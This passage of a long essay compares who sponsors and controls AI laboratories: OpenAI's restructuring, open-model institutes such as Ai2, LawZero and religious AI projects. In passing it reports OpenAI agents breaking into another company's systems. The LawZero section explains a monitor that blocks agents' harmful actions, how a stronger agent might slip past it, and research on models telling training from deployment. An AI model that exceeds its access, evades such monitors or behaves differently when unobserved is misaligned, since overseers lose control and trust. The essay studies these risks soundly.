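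The critics call this a pattern of self-dealing. A stake in a supplier does not prove that OpenAI paid too much, and a board with no ties to the technology industry might not understand what it supervises. But OpenAI's 2019 rules barred directors with a stake in its company from voting on conflicts with its mission. OpenAI has not published the details of its current conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders cannot check whether it is as strict.

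Critics also say that the mission lost its reference to safety during the restructuring. Fortune quotes a scholar, Ebrahim, who reads the change as a sign that OpenAI now puts profits above the safety of its products. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI still uses the mission sentence from its 2018 Charter, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and the mission in its 2021 tax return did not mention safety either. That return did include the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which OpenAI has since removed and which was no longer accurate.

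### The report card and OpenAI's defence

*OpenAI Report Card* finds that the Foundation met the minimum requirements on control but not their intent. On safety, it points to four teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years, the last shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. The paper's evidence about the boards is easy to check and hard to dispute. Its claim that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move is weaker, since he is the sort of person critics had been asking for. The paper also says it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission first, so it was unlikely to give OpenAI a high grade.

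A month earlier, Not For Private Gain (2026) had reviewed 20 commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general. This group also opposed the restructuring, but it judged that OpenAI had kept or presumably kept 13 of the commitments and found no clear breach of any. It had doubts about three important ones, on safety decisions, independent directors and resources for the Foundation. It found no sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization".

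The best evidence in OpenAI's favor is Kolter's testimony that his committee twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, met no resistance, and caused other delays by asking for more information. This comes close to what Rosenbacke and colleagues wanted developers to show, which was a way of stopping that somebody had actually used. The evidence would be stronger if the public knew which models the committee delayed, why, and for how long. A delay of a few weeks costs the company much less than a cancelled product, so the committee has yet to show that it would prevail in a serious dispute with the company.

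OpenAI's broader defence is that it needed the capital, that the Foundation is now far richer, and that the Foundation is still in control.

OpenAI had a strong case for raising the capital if its aim was to build frontier models. During the trial, the judge asked Sutskever whether the technology could have become powerful without substantial funding. "It's the difference between an ant and a cat," he answered. No donor has offered anything like what OpenAI now spends on compute. However, Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, testified that commercial products needed this computing power but the mission did not necessarily, so she and Sutskever disagree more about the charity's purpose than about costs.

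The Foundation is certainly richer. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) put its stake at about $130 billion, while 2% of the same company would have been worth $10 billion. In exchange, it gave up the profits above the caps, which would have been worth most if AGI proved as lucrative as the founders imagined. OpenAI has not published the caps in full, so outsiders cannot work out how successful the company would have to be for the old terms to have been better. David Schizer, an expert witness paid by Musk's lawyers, testified that the non-profit gave up significant value in 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it got in return. He assumed that the facts Musk's lawyers gave him were true. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers advised the board, which approved the 2025 terms unanimously.

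OpenAI's lawyer asked Schizer whether there was any part of its mission that OpenAI could not pursue for lack of money. That question is relevant to the Foundation's grants, but holding so much wealth in company shares makes it harder for the Foundation to oversee the company's releases. If stopping a release cut the share price by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion at the 2025 valuation. It also holds a warrant that pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed. Even a director who sat only on the Foundation's board and cared only about charity would have to weigh a safer release against money for medical research.

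Murray and Andhov, in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026), accept that the Foundation formally controls OpenAI but describe the company as "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". That is a little harsh, because the Foundation has more legal power than an ordinary shareholder with 26%. But the old board had even more legal power and still failed to remove Sam Altman for good in 2023.

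### The non-profit form and the need for investors

The need for investors explains most of what happened in November 2023. Employees had shares to sell, and Microsoft had the money to hire them and the rights to carry on their work. Staff at a charity that paid only salaries would have had no share sale to lose. The need for investors also explains the end of the profit caps and probably the loss of the non-profit's special right to govern AGI. Even Not For Private Gain concedes that this right would be hard to reconcile with selling shares to the public.

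The way charities choose their boards caused a different failure. OpenAI's directors picked their own colleagues and successors, so no outside body had appointed the directors of 2023 or had a reason to defend them. For the same reason, Altman could settle who would replace them in a few days of texts and phone calls, and those replacements became the legal guardians of the mission. That would have been much harder if, for example, several universities had each appointed a director. OpenAI also filled nine of the eleven seats on the Foundation's board with the company's own directors. No investor forced it to do this, and it could have appointed more outsiders without giving up any capital.

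It was also hard for outsiders to make the charity keep its promises. Aprill and her co-authors predicted in January 2024 that regulators would lack the budgets to intervene effectively, that the departed directors would be unwilling to fight, and that perhaps nobody else would be able to sue. The attorneys general did more than predicted. Musk did sue, but the court dismissed his claims because he had waited too long, and it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. A company's shareholders would have had clearer rights to complain, but their complaints would have been about profits.

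Some of the trouble would have arisen under any legal form. Rivals can hire away a donor-funded laboratory's engineers, as they did EleutherAI's, and an executive of any organisation can own shares in its suppliers. OpenAI's ambition to lead also came before its outside investment. It declared in its 2018 Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge, and it sought investors the following year because staying there was expensive. The Charter also says that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI. A laboratory content with helping others could have relied on donations for much longer, although the companies at the frontier might have ignored it.

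## The record of universities, research institutes and volunteer groups

Several universities, institutes and volunteer groups took the more modest course that OpenAI turned down. Most have no investors, and they publish their models for others to study and reuse. None has a frontier model today, so their record is better evidence about who controls such projects than about whether a charity could lead the field.

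### From BLOOM to Olmo and Apertus

EleutherAI and the BigScience Workshop both began by trying to recreate OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to Linåker and colleagues. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the usual measure of a model's size. BigScience released BLOOM, with 176 billion, in 2022. For a short time, volunteers with a government supercomputer could match the size of a famous company model about two years after it appeared. EleutherAI's largest model in 2022 had 20 billion parameters. In 2023 it released Pythia, a set of smaller models with copies saved throughout training so that researchers could study how abilities develop.

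Institutes with paid staff built most of the models that followed. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit set up in 2014 by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, released its first Olmo models in February 2024 and Olmo 3 in November 2025, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026). Ai2 published Olmo 3's training data, code and checkpoints (copies saved during training) along with the finished weights (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Developers call such a model fully open, whereas an open-weight model may come with only its weights. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, released K2-V2 that December.

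| Model | Sponsor | Money and compute | Parameters | What is public | Who decides | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience volunteers and the company Hugging Face | Hugging Face's staff; French state supercomputer | 176 billion | Weights and code, with limits on use; part of the data | Hugging Face, in the last resort | As large as GPT-3 (2020) |
| Pythia (2023) | EleutherAI | Donations and grants; compute from companies | Up to 12 billion | Everything | EleutherAI's core staff | A research tool, never near the frontier |
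| Olmo 3.1 (December 2025) and Olmicro (November 2026) | Ai2 | An Allen foundation, the US government and Nvidia | 32 billion; 0.3 to 2.7 billion | Everything | Ai2's managers and board | Olmo 3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) |
| Apertus (September 2025) | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre | Swiss public money; the Alps supercomputer | 8 and 70 billion | Everything | The three institutions | Near the best fully open models in multilingual tests |
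| K2-V2 (December 2025) | MBZUAI | Abu Dhabi's government | 70 billion | Weights, data and training history | The university's Institute of Foundation Models | Close to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (April 2025) |

The developers chose most of the comparisons in the last column, and chose ones that made their models look good, but even these rivals were months or years old. *K2-V2* (2025) describes its model as approaching Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that trailed the best closed ones. Olmo 3 was more competitive within its size class. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, written by one of the model's developers, calls it the best base model with 32 billion parameters.

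Ai2 made Olmo 3.1 by training Olmo 3 for another 21 days on 224 chips, Data Phoenix reports. A company with 100,000 similar chips could do the same computing in just over an hour.

Nathan Lambert, who led Olmo's post-training, estimated on an Interconnects podcast that the best Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to six months, and that American ones usually trail by eight or nine. Companies make most of those models. Ai2's flagship, Olmo 3, is now a year old, so it must be further behind than that. Ai2's autumn 2026 announcements include software for training larger models, but no Olmo 4. *Introducing Olmicro* presents Ai2's newest language models, which are less than a tenth the size of Olmo 3, as a way to study training on modest compute.

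Companies, as well as non-profits, release fully open models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters, of which it uses 2.8 billion at a time. Its developers trained it entirely on chips from AMD, Nvidia's competitor. They published the data mixtures, code and checkpoints to help others develop models on AMD's hardware, which can benefit AMD considerably.

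### Who has the final say

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 such projects to find out who runs them. They started with the 250 most downloaded adapted models on Hugging Face, then added community projects they already knew that the list had missed. Most interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and a second researcher reviewed the coding of each transcript. For most projects, the study relies on one person's account, and one author works for Hugging Face, which ran two of the 14. The study is good evidence of how particular projects make decisions, but it can't show how common each arrangement is.

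In the volunteer projects the study covers, paid staff make the important decisions, whether the sponsor is a non-profit or a company.

Hugging Face, the company behind BigScience, had the final decision through its chief scientific officer, and only the company dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. Most of its employees took part, and between 12 and 45 people worked on the project full time. BigScience still looked the more democratic project, since its thousand or so volunteers divided into working groups for data, modelling and organisation. Volunteers who disagreed could leave, but they would lose access to the supercomputer.

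At EleutherAI, which has a non-profit sponsor, the staff control the two main software libraries. The group's interviewee said that the staff value outside opinions on them, but "we are the decision makers". Thousands of people depend on those libraries, so a careless change could break much of their work. Volunteers have more freedom on side projects, and sometimes lead official ones when the staff are too busy. The SpeakLeash Foundation, which makes the Polish model Bielik, works similarly. Its community has about 100 active members, and contributors gave more than 60,000 answers to surveys on toxic content, but the founders decide how to train the model.

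The sponsors' motives differ. Hugging Face used what it learned from BigScience to improve its website and software, and some contributors took techniques from the project to the AI companies Mistral and Cohere. EleutherAI's interviewee said that a non-profit does not need to make others depend on it. This is a non-profit's description of itself, though giving away the software is consistent with it.

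Non-profit and company sponsorship can also be hard to tell apart. More than 3,000 people contributed to Aya, a multilingual model that Cohere's non-profit arm coordinated. Linåker and colleagues list it as non-profit-sponsored in one part of their study and as company-sponsored in another. Either label is defensible, which is a good reason to check who pays a sponsor's staff as well as its legal form.

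Universities rely more on contracts. AI Singapore, part of the National University of Singapore, needs a formal agreement for most outside contributions. In the German project OpenGPT-X, a grant agreement gave each of ten organisations its own job, such as filtering data or evaluating the model. These arrangements are slow, but they record who is responsible for what. EleutherAI's interviewee said BigScience's committees were also slow, and thought they produced compromise where the project needed direction. A large university consortium building a frontier model would have the same problems, with much more at stake.

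### When a donor of compute becomes the sponsor

Access to compute was one of the biggest obstacles the interviewees described. Public supercomputing centres often help because they want demanding projects to test their machines. France's Jean Zay centre invited BigScience to use its supercomputer, and Poland's Cyfronet centre did the computing for Bielik.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) traces Switzerland's decision to build the Apertus language model to the launch of Alps, a public supercomputer with 11,000 Nvidia chips. The Swiss also wanted more control over AI and more respect for the owners of training data, but they might never have acted on those aims without Alps. *Apertus* (2025) acknowledges a grant from the supercomputing centre and support from Hugging Face and the telecoms company Swisscom. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) calls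 technical help from Nvidia and the computer maker HPE "instrumental", which suggests that a project can depend on its suppliers' engineers even when the machine is publicly owned.

A project's sponsor is whoever has the final say over it, so a donor does not become the sponsor just because the project depends on its support. A donor of compute becomes the sponsor in effect when the project could not replace the machines in time and the donor's wishes determine what it builds or releases. The French state could have stopped BLOOM by withdrawing its supercomputer, but Hugging Face made the decisions about the model. The Swiss supercomputing centre is openly one of Apertus's sponsors.

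According to the National Science Foundation (NSF), Ai2 won $152 million over five years in August 2025 to build open models for science, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. Nvidia says its contribution includes its own computers and software. The cloud company Cirrascale manages the cluster that the award paid for, which began work near Austin, Texas, in May 2026. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) explains that the government's share is a cooperative agreement, a form that American agencies use when they expect to be substantially involved in the work. GeekWire reports that the award was part of the White House's AI Action Plan, so political support for it may not outlast the people who wrote the plan.

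Lambert (2026) argues that Nvidia supports open models to avoid depending on a few giant customers, who would develop their own chips and cut into its profits. That interest currently fits Ai2's mission well. But Lambert also called the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback for American open models. If Lambert is right, Ai2's prospects depend partly on who runs its chip supplier, which should not be true of a non-profit.

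Gifts can also steer a laboratory's research without any threat. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn one of Google's own weather models into an open tool for projecting climate change. Few people would object to that tool, but Google chose the starting point, and researchers who work on it are unavailable for projects Ai2 might have chosen itself.

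None of these donors appears to have the last word at Ai2. Its main funder may come closer.

### Ai2 loses its chief executive and changes course

Ai2 gets most of its money from the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that follows Paul Allen's instructions. In March 2026 people who knew the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its general annual support with grants for specific proposals, and that it would probably favour practical uses of AI over building open foundation models. A spokesperson said that Ai2's mission had not changed and that the fund was still working out its strategy. If the fund pays out 5% a year, it has about $155 million to spend, which is enough to replace Nvidia's whole contribution, but it would do so only if it wanted Ai2 to keep making large models.

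Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, resigned the same month to work on larger models than Ai2 could pay for. According to GeekWire, Ai2's chair, Bill Hilf, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to ask whether trying to keep up was the best use of charitable money. Microsoft then hired Farhadi, along with Ai2's chief operating officer and two leading researchers, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo. By August Farhadi was running Microsoft's Superintelligence team, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026).

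Lambert left in June. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he admits the team was too slow to react to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He also says he never got another big project going after Olmo 3. Ai2 had only about 200 staff at the start of the year, so it will have felt these losses more than a large company would.

The board's decision is easy to defend. OpenAI faced the same costs in 2019 and brought in investors, who then gained a great deal of power over it. Ai2 has given up scale instead, and it still publishes its work in full. It had secured money for all its 2026 programmes before Farhadi left, and at least one founding member of the Olmo team has since returned. But Ai2's experience also shows that a non-profit can do without investors and still not be independent. A single foundation may be able to end a line of research by changing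 its priorities, even if it has no role in the laboratory and no say over its releases.

Grants that fix each partner's tasks in advance suit university AI projects poorly, because the field may change completely before the money runs out. The OpenGPT-X project applied for its grant in 2021, hoping to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. Its model, Teuken-7B, has 7 billion parameters and took 800,000 chip-hours to train, plus more for experiments. This was a large expense for German taxpayers, but a cluster of 100,000 chips could do the same amount of training in about eight hours.

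### What full openness is good for

The best argument for academic sponsorship is that outsiders can check the work. Land and Bartolo found that some odd strings of text make language models fail in strange but repeatable ways. They suspected that those strings had rarely appeared in the models' training data. Anyone can test that on a fully open model by searching its training data. An Ai2 developer told Linåker and colleagues that the finding led to work that improved Ai2's own models.

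Ai2 lists other problems that independent researchers have found by using its published material, including unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and the reuse of human-written text. Ai2 chose these examples, and all of them reflect well on openness. But most of these studies would have been much harder if the developer had published only the model's weights, and some would have been impossible if it had kept the weights private too.

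Publishing everything also saves other laboratories money, because they can read the results of failed experiments instead of repeating them. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes to exploration and the rest to the final model. This saving is the strongest reply to the complaint that models behind the frontier waste charitable money.

Full openness is difficult to achieve. *Project Greenhouse* does not count DR Tulu, a research agent with a public training pipeline, as fully open, because its developers started from an open-weight model whose original training data is not fully available. A university that builds on a company's weights in this way saves a lot of money but can't disclose everything that went into the result.

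The academic habit of publishing and moving on works less well once other people start using a model. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released a post-training dataset called Infinity Instruct, and within three months developers elsewhere had used it on more than 130 models. If someone had then found that the data taught models to give dangerous medical advice, the institute could not have withdrawn it from those models, and no contract obliged their developers to heed a warning. Linåker and colleagues found that the makers of a model often have little direct contact with the people who adapt it, and that many lack the staff to support what they release.

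Relying on volunteers makes this problem worse, because they have no duty to stay. Masakhane, a group that works on African languages, hired a community manager after finding that volunteers left when their jobs or lives changed. A university can at least promise that someone will still answer emails in five years, though research grants seldom pay for this.

These weaknesses do little harm while the models are small and well behind the frontier. But if a university applied the same policy to a system that could help someone make a weapon, it would be giving the system away permanently, with nobody in charge of what happened next. Academic sponsors that reached the frontier might therefore have to give up what makes them easiest to trust.

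### LawZero's attempt to build something else

Yoshua Bengio's LawZero is trying to develop a different kind of AI system rather than compete to build the largest model. LawZero argues that understanding, however deep, can be separated from any preference about how the world should turn out. It hopes to build an AI that, like a scientific theory, describes the world without prescribing how it should be. This system, called Scientist AI, would have neither memory nor goals, so in theory it would have no reason to deceive anyone.

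One use of Scientist AI would be as a guard for other companies' agents, which are AI systems that act on their own. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that it would cause harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate is above a set limit (SiliconANGLE, 2025). For example, if a hospital's agent wants to cancel a drug delivery, and Scientist AI puts the chance of harm at 4% when the hospital's limit is 1%, the system blocks the cancellation and the delivery goes ahead.

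This works only if the guard can assess the situation about as well as the agent can. A much more capable agent could propose an action whose danger the guard failed to detect. LawZero would then need either to build a very capable system itself, at roughly the cost of a frontier system, or to find a way for a weaker system to check a stronger one. Companies would also have to install the guard and accept that it would block some of their agents' actions. Setting the 1% limit would be as much a commercial decision as a scientific one, because a stricter limit would block more harmless actions.

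LawZero started with nearly $30 million from donors including Skype's founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to Campus Technology. Anthropic now spends that much on compute in under seven hours. In June 2025 Bengio expected LawZero's funding to last about 18 months, until roughly December 2026.

In August 2025 the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms, according to LawZero (2025). *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that this took LawZero's total funding above $35 million. In February 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced a letter of intent to make the government a "meaningful backer", but The Logic could not learn how much money LawZero wanted. A letter of intent is not a payment, but a government would be a useful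 counterweight to donors who mostly made their money in technology.

LawZero has published research but does not yet appear to have a finished guard. In February, it was still referring to the "next phase of development" of its system, Scientist AI. Its publications include an outline of Scientist AI's main components and a study that raises the possibility that a model could distinguish training from ordinary use by the kind of random noise in its own workings. Such a model might behave well in training and differently afterwards, so this possibility matters to all developers, whether or not they adopt Scientist AI.

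Bengio told Fortune in January that commercial pressure to automate work was "irresistible". LawZero has a prominent board partly because he fears that someone would misuse even a safe system. An AI with no goals would still answer the questions of whoever controlled it, and a very good adviser is valuable to a tyrant. LawZero recruited its board before it had anything dangerous to protect. OpenAI similarly set up its board in its early years, but that board failed once the staff and a large partner had something to lose. LawZero's board has not yet had to refuse anyone something that valuable.

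## The record of religious bodies

Religious bodies have even less experience of running an AI laboratory than LawZero's board, which has had little to refuse so far. No religious body appears to have sponsored a general-purpose model near the frontier. Companies, universities and a government ministry have built most of what people call religious AI.

A religious body might build an AI model, pay for one, advise the people who build one, or judge the result. Talk of "Catholic AI" or "Christian AI" tends to obscure the differences between these roles, and doing one well is little evidence that a religious body could do another.

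| Project | Role | Who runs it | What a religious body contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magisterium AI, a Catholic chatbot | Building | Longbeard, a private company | The Vatican lets Longbeard copy some books |
| Ephrem, a small Catholic model due in 2027 | Building | Longbeard | No official part |
| Fanar, a set of Arabic models | Building | A Qatari university institute, for a government ministry | The sponsor is the state |
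| DELTA, a Christian framework for AI ethics | Advising | The University of Notre Dame | A Catholic university writes it |
| Talks about the values of Anthropic's model Claude | Advising | Anthropic | Religious thinkers attend |
| AllFaith Benchmark, a test of how models treat religion | Judging | Four religious universities | A Latter-day Saint university leads it |

No church paid for a model in any of these cases. Investors fund the popular Christian apps. Creed, a chatbot with about 25,000 daily users, got $500,000 from a start-up programme run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and then raised $4.2 million, according to Christianity Today (2026). Its Romanian rival Bible Chat raised €13.4 million in February 2025, according to Tech.eu's *How Romanian startup Bible Chat turned Christian AI into a global phenomenon* (2025).

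Work on AI ethics has received more money than either app. Deseret News reports that the Lilly Endowment, a private foundation, gave a Notre Dame institute $50 million to develop a Christian ethical framework for AI, more than LawZero had raised by August 2025. The University of Notre Dame's *DELTA* presents the framework, which draws on over 140 interviews with Christian scholars and clergy.

### How Magisterium AI and Ephrem work

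"Magisterium" is the Latin term for the Catholic Church's teaching authority and for the teaching itself. The name makes the chatbot look official, but its developer, Longbeard, is a for-profit company with about 22 staff. Longbeard's founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, told Deseret News that the Church had never objected to the project but had no official agreement with it. The Vatican has waived copyright on at least one important reference work, and Pope Leo XIV sent a letter to a 2025 conference that Sanders helped to organise. Neither the waiver nor the letter gives bishops any say over what Longbeard releases.

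Sanders described the system in The Cognitive Revolution's *What is Catholic AI?*. When someone asks a question, software searches a library of Church documents for relevant passages and gives them to an ordinary language model, which writes an answer based on them. Longbeard started with about 600 documents, including the Catechism and the Code of Canon Law. It expected factual questions, but users described their own troubles and asked what the Church would say to them, and the system answered badly. Sanders considered shutting it down, but decided people would only go back to ChatGPT. Longbeard added homilies and public addresses in which popes apply doctrine to everyday life, and the answers improved. By May 2026 the library held over 32,000 texts, according to Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics*.

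A company rather than a church therefore decided to keep a faulty source of Catholic advice online. Its reason was that users would otherwise use a worse source, a justification almost any AI developer could give.

Longbeard also depends on bigger companies. It has switched between several developers' models, and it dropped an early Google model that refused to answer some questions about Church teaching. Sanders told The Cognitive Revolution that the chatbot ran on an open-source model, while Forbes says it relies on Gemini and GPT models. When publicity overwhelmed the service in 2023, Philip Larrey, a priest who advises Longbeard, asked OpenAI's Sam Altman for more computing capacity, and the service was running again the next day. Sanders doubts that the project would exist without Altman's help.

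He now warns the Church against this kind of dependence. "Whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say," he told Shiner (2026) in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, an interview that appeared on Crux, a news site that Longbeard sponsors. He is right, but his warning also applies to Longbeard, which the Church does not own.

Longbeard hopes Ephrem will make it more independent. It is training the model from scratch because Sanders found that adjusting an existing one worked poorly on unusual questions. He also worries that a company's model contains many competing value systems and might produce something "crazy" in one answer out of a hundred. Ephrem's second version has 3 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as Olmo 3. Training on less data keeps the cost down but weakens the model's reasoning and command of languages. Sanders says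 it scored 50% better than its nearest competitor on Longbeard's own test of fidelity to Church teaching.

Even when finished, Ephrem would rely on a leading model for questions outside its training. Sanders wants it to recognise these questions, pass them to that model, and compare the replies with Catholic teaching. For example, if a user asked about treatment for a dying parent, the larger model would supply the medical facts and Ephrem would flag any advice that conflicted with doctrine. ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026) describes the planned product as a personal spiritual companion.

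Longbeard does not appear to have published the cost of training Ephrem. The start-up has raised $3 million, according to PulseAugur's *Catholic AI chatbot startup Magisterium AI raises $3M*, a summary of the Forbes article. Anthropic currently spends that much on compute about every 40 minutes. Longbeard counted up to 100,000 monthly users of Magisterium AI in mid-2025, according to The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025). Subscriptions start at $3.99 a month, but Sanders expects to earn more in the long run by recommending publishers' books and videos alongside the answers. Someone who asked how to cope with grief might then get a reading list that Longbeard had a financial interest in.

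### Catholic critics of Catholic chatbots

In 2023 Larrey told Religion News Service that Magisterium AI used only official Church documents. "It's never going to give you a wrong or false answer," he said. Two years later the Catholic scholar Phyllis Zagano asked it three times what the Church teaches about women deacons. It replied that the Church definitively teaches that women cannot be deacons, and cited two articles from a conservative academic journal. Zagano (2025) points out that the Church was still discussing the question. She has long argued for women deacons, so she is not a neutral judge, but the two articles were not official Church documents.

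Whoever chooses the documents therefore also chooses which doctrine the chatbot presents. A church that ran its own chatbot would at least have the authority to decide which texts count as its teaching, but Longbeard does not. Most users would not notice that Longbeard had made the choice for them.

The Catholic magazine New Polity objects to all chatbots because it considers talking to something that cannot converse irrational. Its article *Delete Magisterium AI* adds an objection more relevant to sponsorship, that Christians have always received the faith from witnesses who stand behind what they say, and nobody stands behind a chatbot's answer. According to Catholic Stand's *"Magisterium" is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT*, Sanders replied that the AI has no teaching authority, just as a law library is not a judge. That analogy would fit a search engine better, because Magisterium AI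 does roughly the equivalent of writing an opinion on a visitor's case, which a law library does not do. If it gave a woman bad advice about leaving a violent husband, she could complain to Longbeard, but no bishop would have to account for the advice.

Official sponsorship would give her someone to complain to. It would also make the Church answerable for every sentence the machine produced, which may be a good reason for bishops not to sponsor it.

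### Fanar and Way of the Future

Fanar is an example of a state-backed system that looks religious. The Qatar Computing Research Institute, part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, developed it with sponsorship from Qatar's communications ministry. One of its first two language models has 7 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on nearly a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic, English and computer code. The other has 9 billion parameters and was built on Google's open-weight model Gemma 2. When a user asks about Islam, a separate system retrieves religious texts to support the answer, much as Magisterium AI does.

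The Fanar models are general-purpose and larger than Ephrem, though still far below the frontier. Qatar's technology ministry said its aim was sovereign technology, meaning AI that Qatar itself controls. Islam is the state religion, but the ministry answers to the government, not to a council of religious scholars. Fanar is therefore evidence that a small, rich state can sponsor a model that serves Muslims, but not that a mosque, a seminary or an Islamic charity could.

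Way of the Future came closer to being a church with an AI project, at least on paper. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded it to promote the worship of a deity based on AI, and planned to support research towards creating one. The IRS granted it tax exemption in 2017. It had built nothing of note when Levandowski closed it at the end of 2020 and gave its roughly $175,000 to a civil rights charity. In 2023 he said he was reviving it.

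Levandowski brought AI under a purpose that American charity law accepts by making it the object of a religion. Unlike Rockefeller, he did not need to persuade a legislature, only the tax authorities, who do not check whether a church could build advanced AI safely.

### What Leo XIV asks of those who control AI

Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, on May 25, 2026. Much of the letter, *Magnifica Humanitas*, concerns who holds power over AI. Leo writes that states once directed most innovation, but the main drivers are now private companies, which often have more resources than governments. He argues that when a few companies control the data and computing resources, their power tends to become opaque and escape public oversight.

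His answer relies on subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that higher authorities should not take over what families, local communities and associations can do for themselves. Catholics have often used it to argue against an overbearing state, but Leo applies it to technology companies, which he treats as the highest level of authority in digital life. He wants them to accept independent checks, open their algorithms to scrutiny, share data fairly, and give people a way to appeal. He also wants schools, universities and religious institutions to have a voice in the decisions.

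Leo also rejects the idea that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". He argues that making AI more moral "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few". He asks for open debate about the ethical frameworks that developers use, because otherwise whoever controls AI will impose their own moral vision on everyone else.

A church that built a dominant model would fail this test as clearly as a company would. Like a company's leaders, cardinals are few, and their moral vision would be just as hard to see inside a trained system. Leo's own biblical example is Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family a section. Under that approach, the Church might contribute to many projects, but it would have no better claim than a company to run the dominant one.

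Leo applies these principles to the Church, calling his teaching an examination of conscience for it. He asks for regular assessments of how ministers use their authority and for "genuine, rather than merely nominal, participatory bodies". But the encyclical creates no outside body that could enforce these requests.

On October 30 the pope told AI researchers at the Vatican that the ethical principles were already known and that the "most urgent" need was for international institutions to apply them. He wanted these institutions to have shared standards, independent oversight, and ways to challenge decisions and repair harm, according to the Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). The Future of Life Institute co-sponsored the meeting.

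The Vatican's own arrangements are at an early stage. In May Leo approved an AI commission with members from four Vatican departments and three pontifical academies, whose tasks include drafting policy on the use of AI. Its president, Cardinal Michael Czerny, said after a conference in November that the Vatican could use AI to work more efficiently, but that "relevant norms and guidelines need to be implemented" first (Shiner, 2026, *Catholic AI*). A commission made up of Vatican bodies is a sensible way to coordinate office software, but if the Vatican ever built a powerful model, the commission would not be the independent oversight that Leo wants for others.

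### Advice that nobody has to take

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in seeking religious advice. In late March 2026, about 15 religious thinkers met its staff to discuss Claude's constitution, the written principles Anthropic uses to shape the model's behavior. A second meeting in April included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint participants.

Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who took part, believes that Anthropic was sincere. But he told Scientific American (*The pope is warning about AI*) that the people at his meeting listened with interest but were unsure what to do with the ideas afterwards. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, thinks it may be more useful to look at what companies do and at their business incentives than to ask whether they mean what they say. Her approach suits the evidence better, since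 outsiders cannot tell whether any sentence of the constitution changed because a theologian objected.

Churches have struggled for years to get people to listen to the principles they set out. The Vatican launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles, in 2020, and Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Salesforce have signed it. Larrey, who has spent much of his time urging technology executives to think about morality, told Deseret News that stating principles was easy, "but who's going to listen to you?"

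A religious adviser can also get too close to a company. When Pope Leo presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, he invited the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah to speak. Olah admitted that every frontier laboratory, including his own, faces incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. His admission was useful to the Church, and Anthropic benefited from appearing beside the pope, but neither gained any control over the other.

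### Religious tests of AI models

Religious organisations have made more progress in evaluating models. The largest joint effort is the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI). Deseret News (2026) lists its partners as Brigham Young University (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish).

In May 2026 the consortium asked 1,125 American adults whether they expected religion to come up in answers to various ethical and personal questions, and collected 11,250 ratings. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that the consortium also tested 27 models on 150 questions about topics such as grief, marriage and addiction. The models consistently left out religious perspectives. BYU announced that all major models "ignore faith", but the researchers made the milder recommendation that a model should recognise when religion is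 relevant without assuming that the user wants it.

Asking the public was a good decision because it gave the researchers a standard that did not come from clergy. But the standard is American, so a model that met it might mention God too often for Swedes and too rarely for Nigerians.

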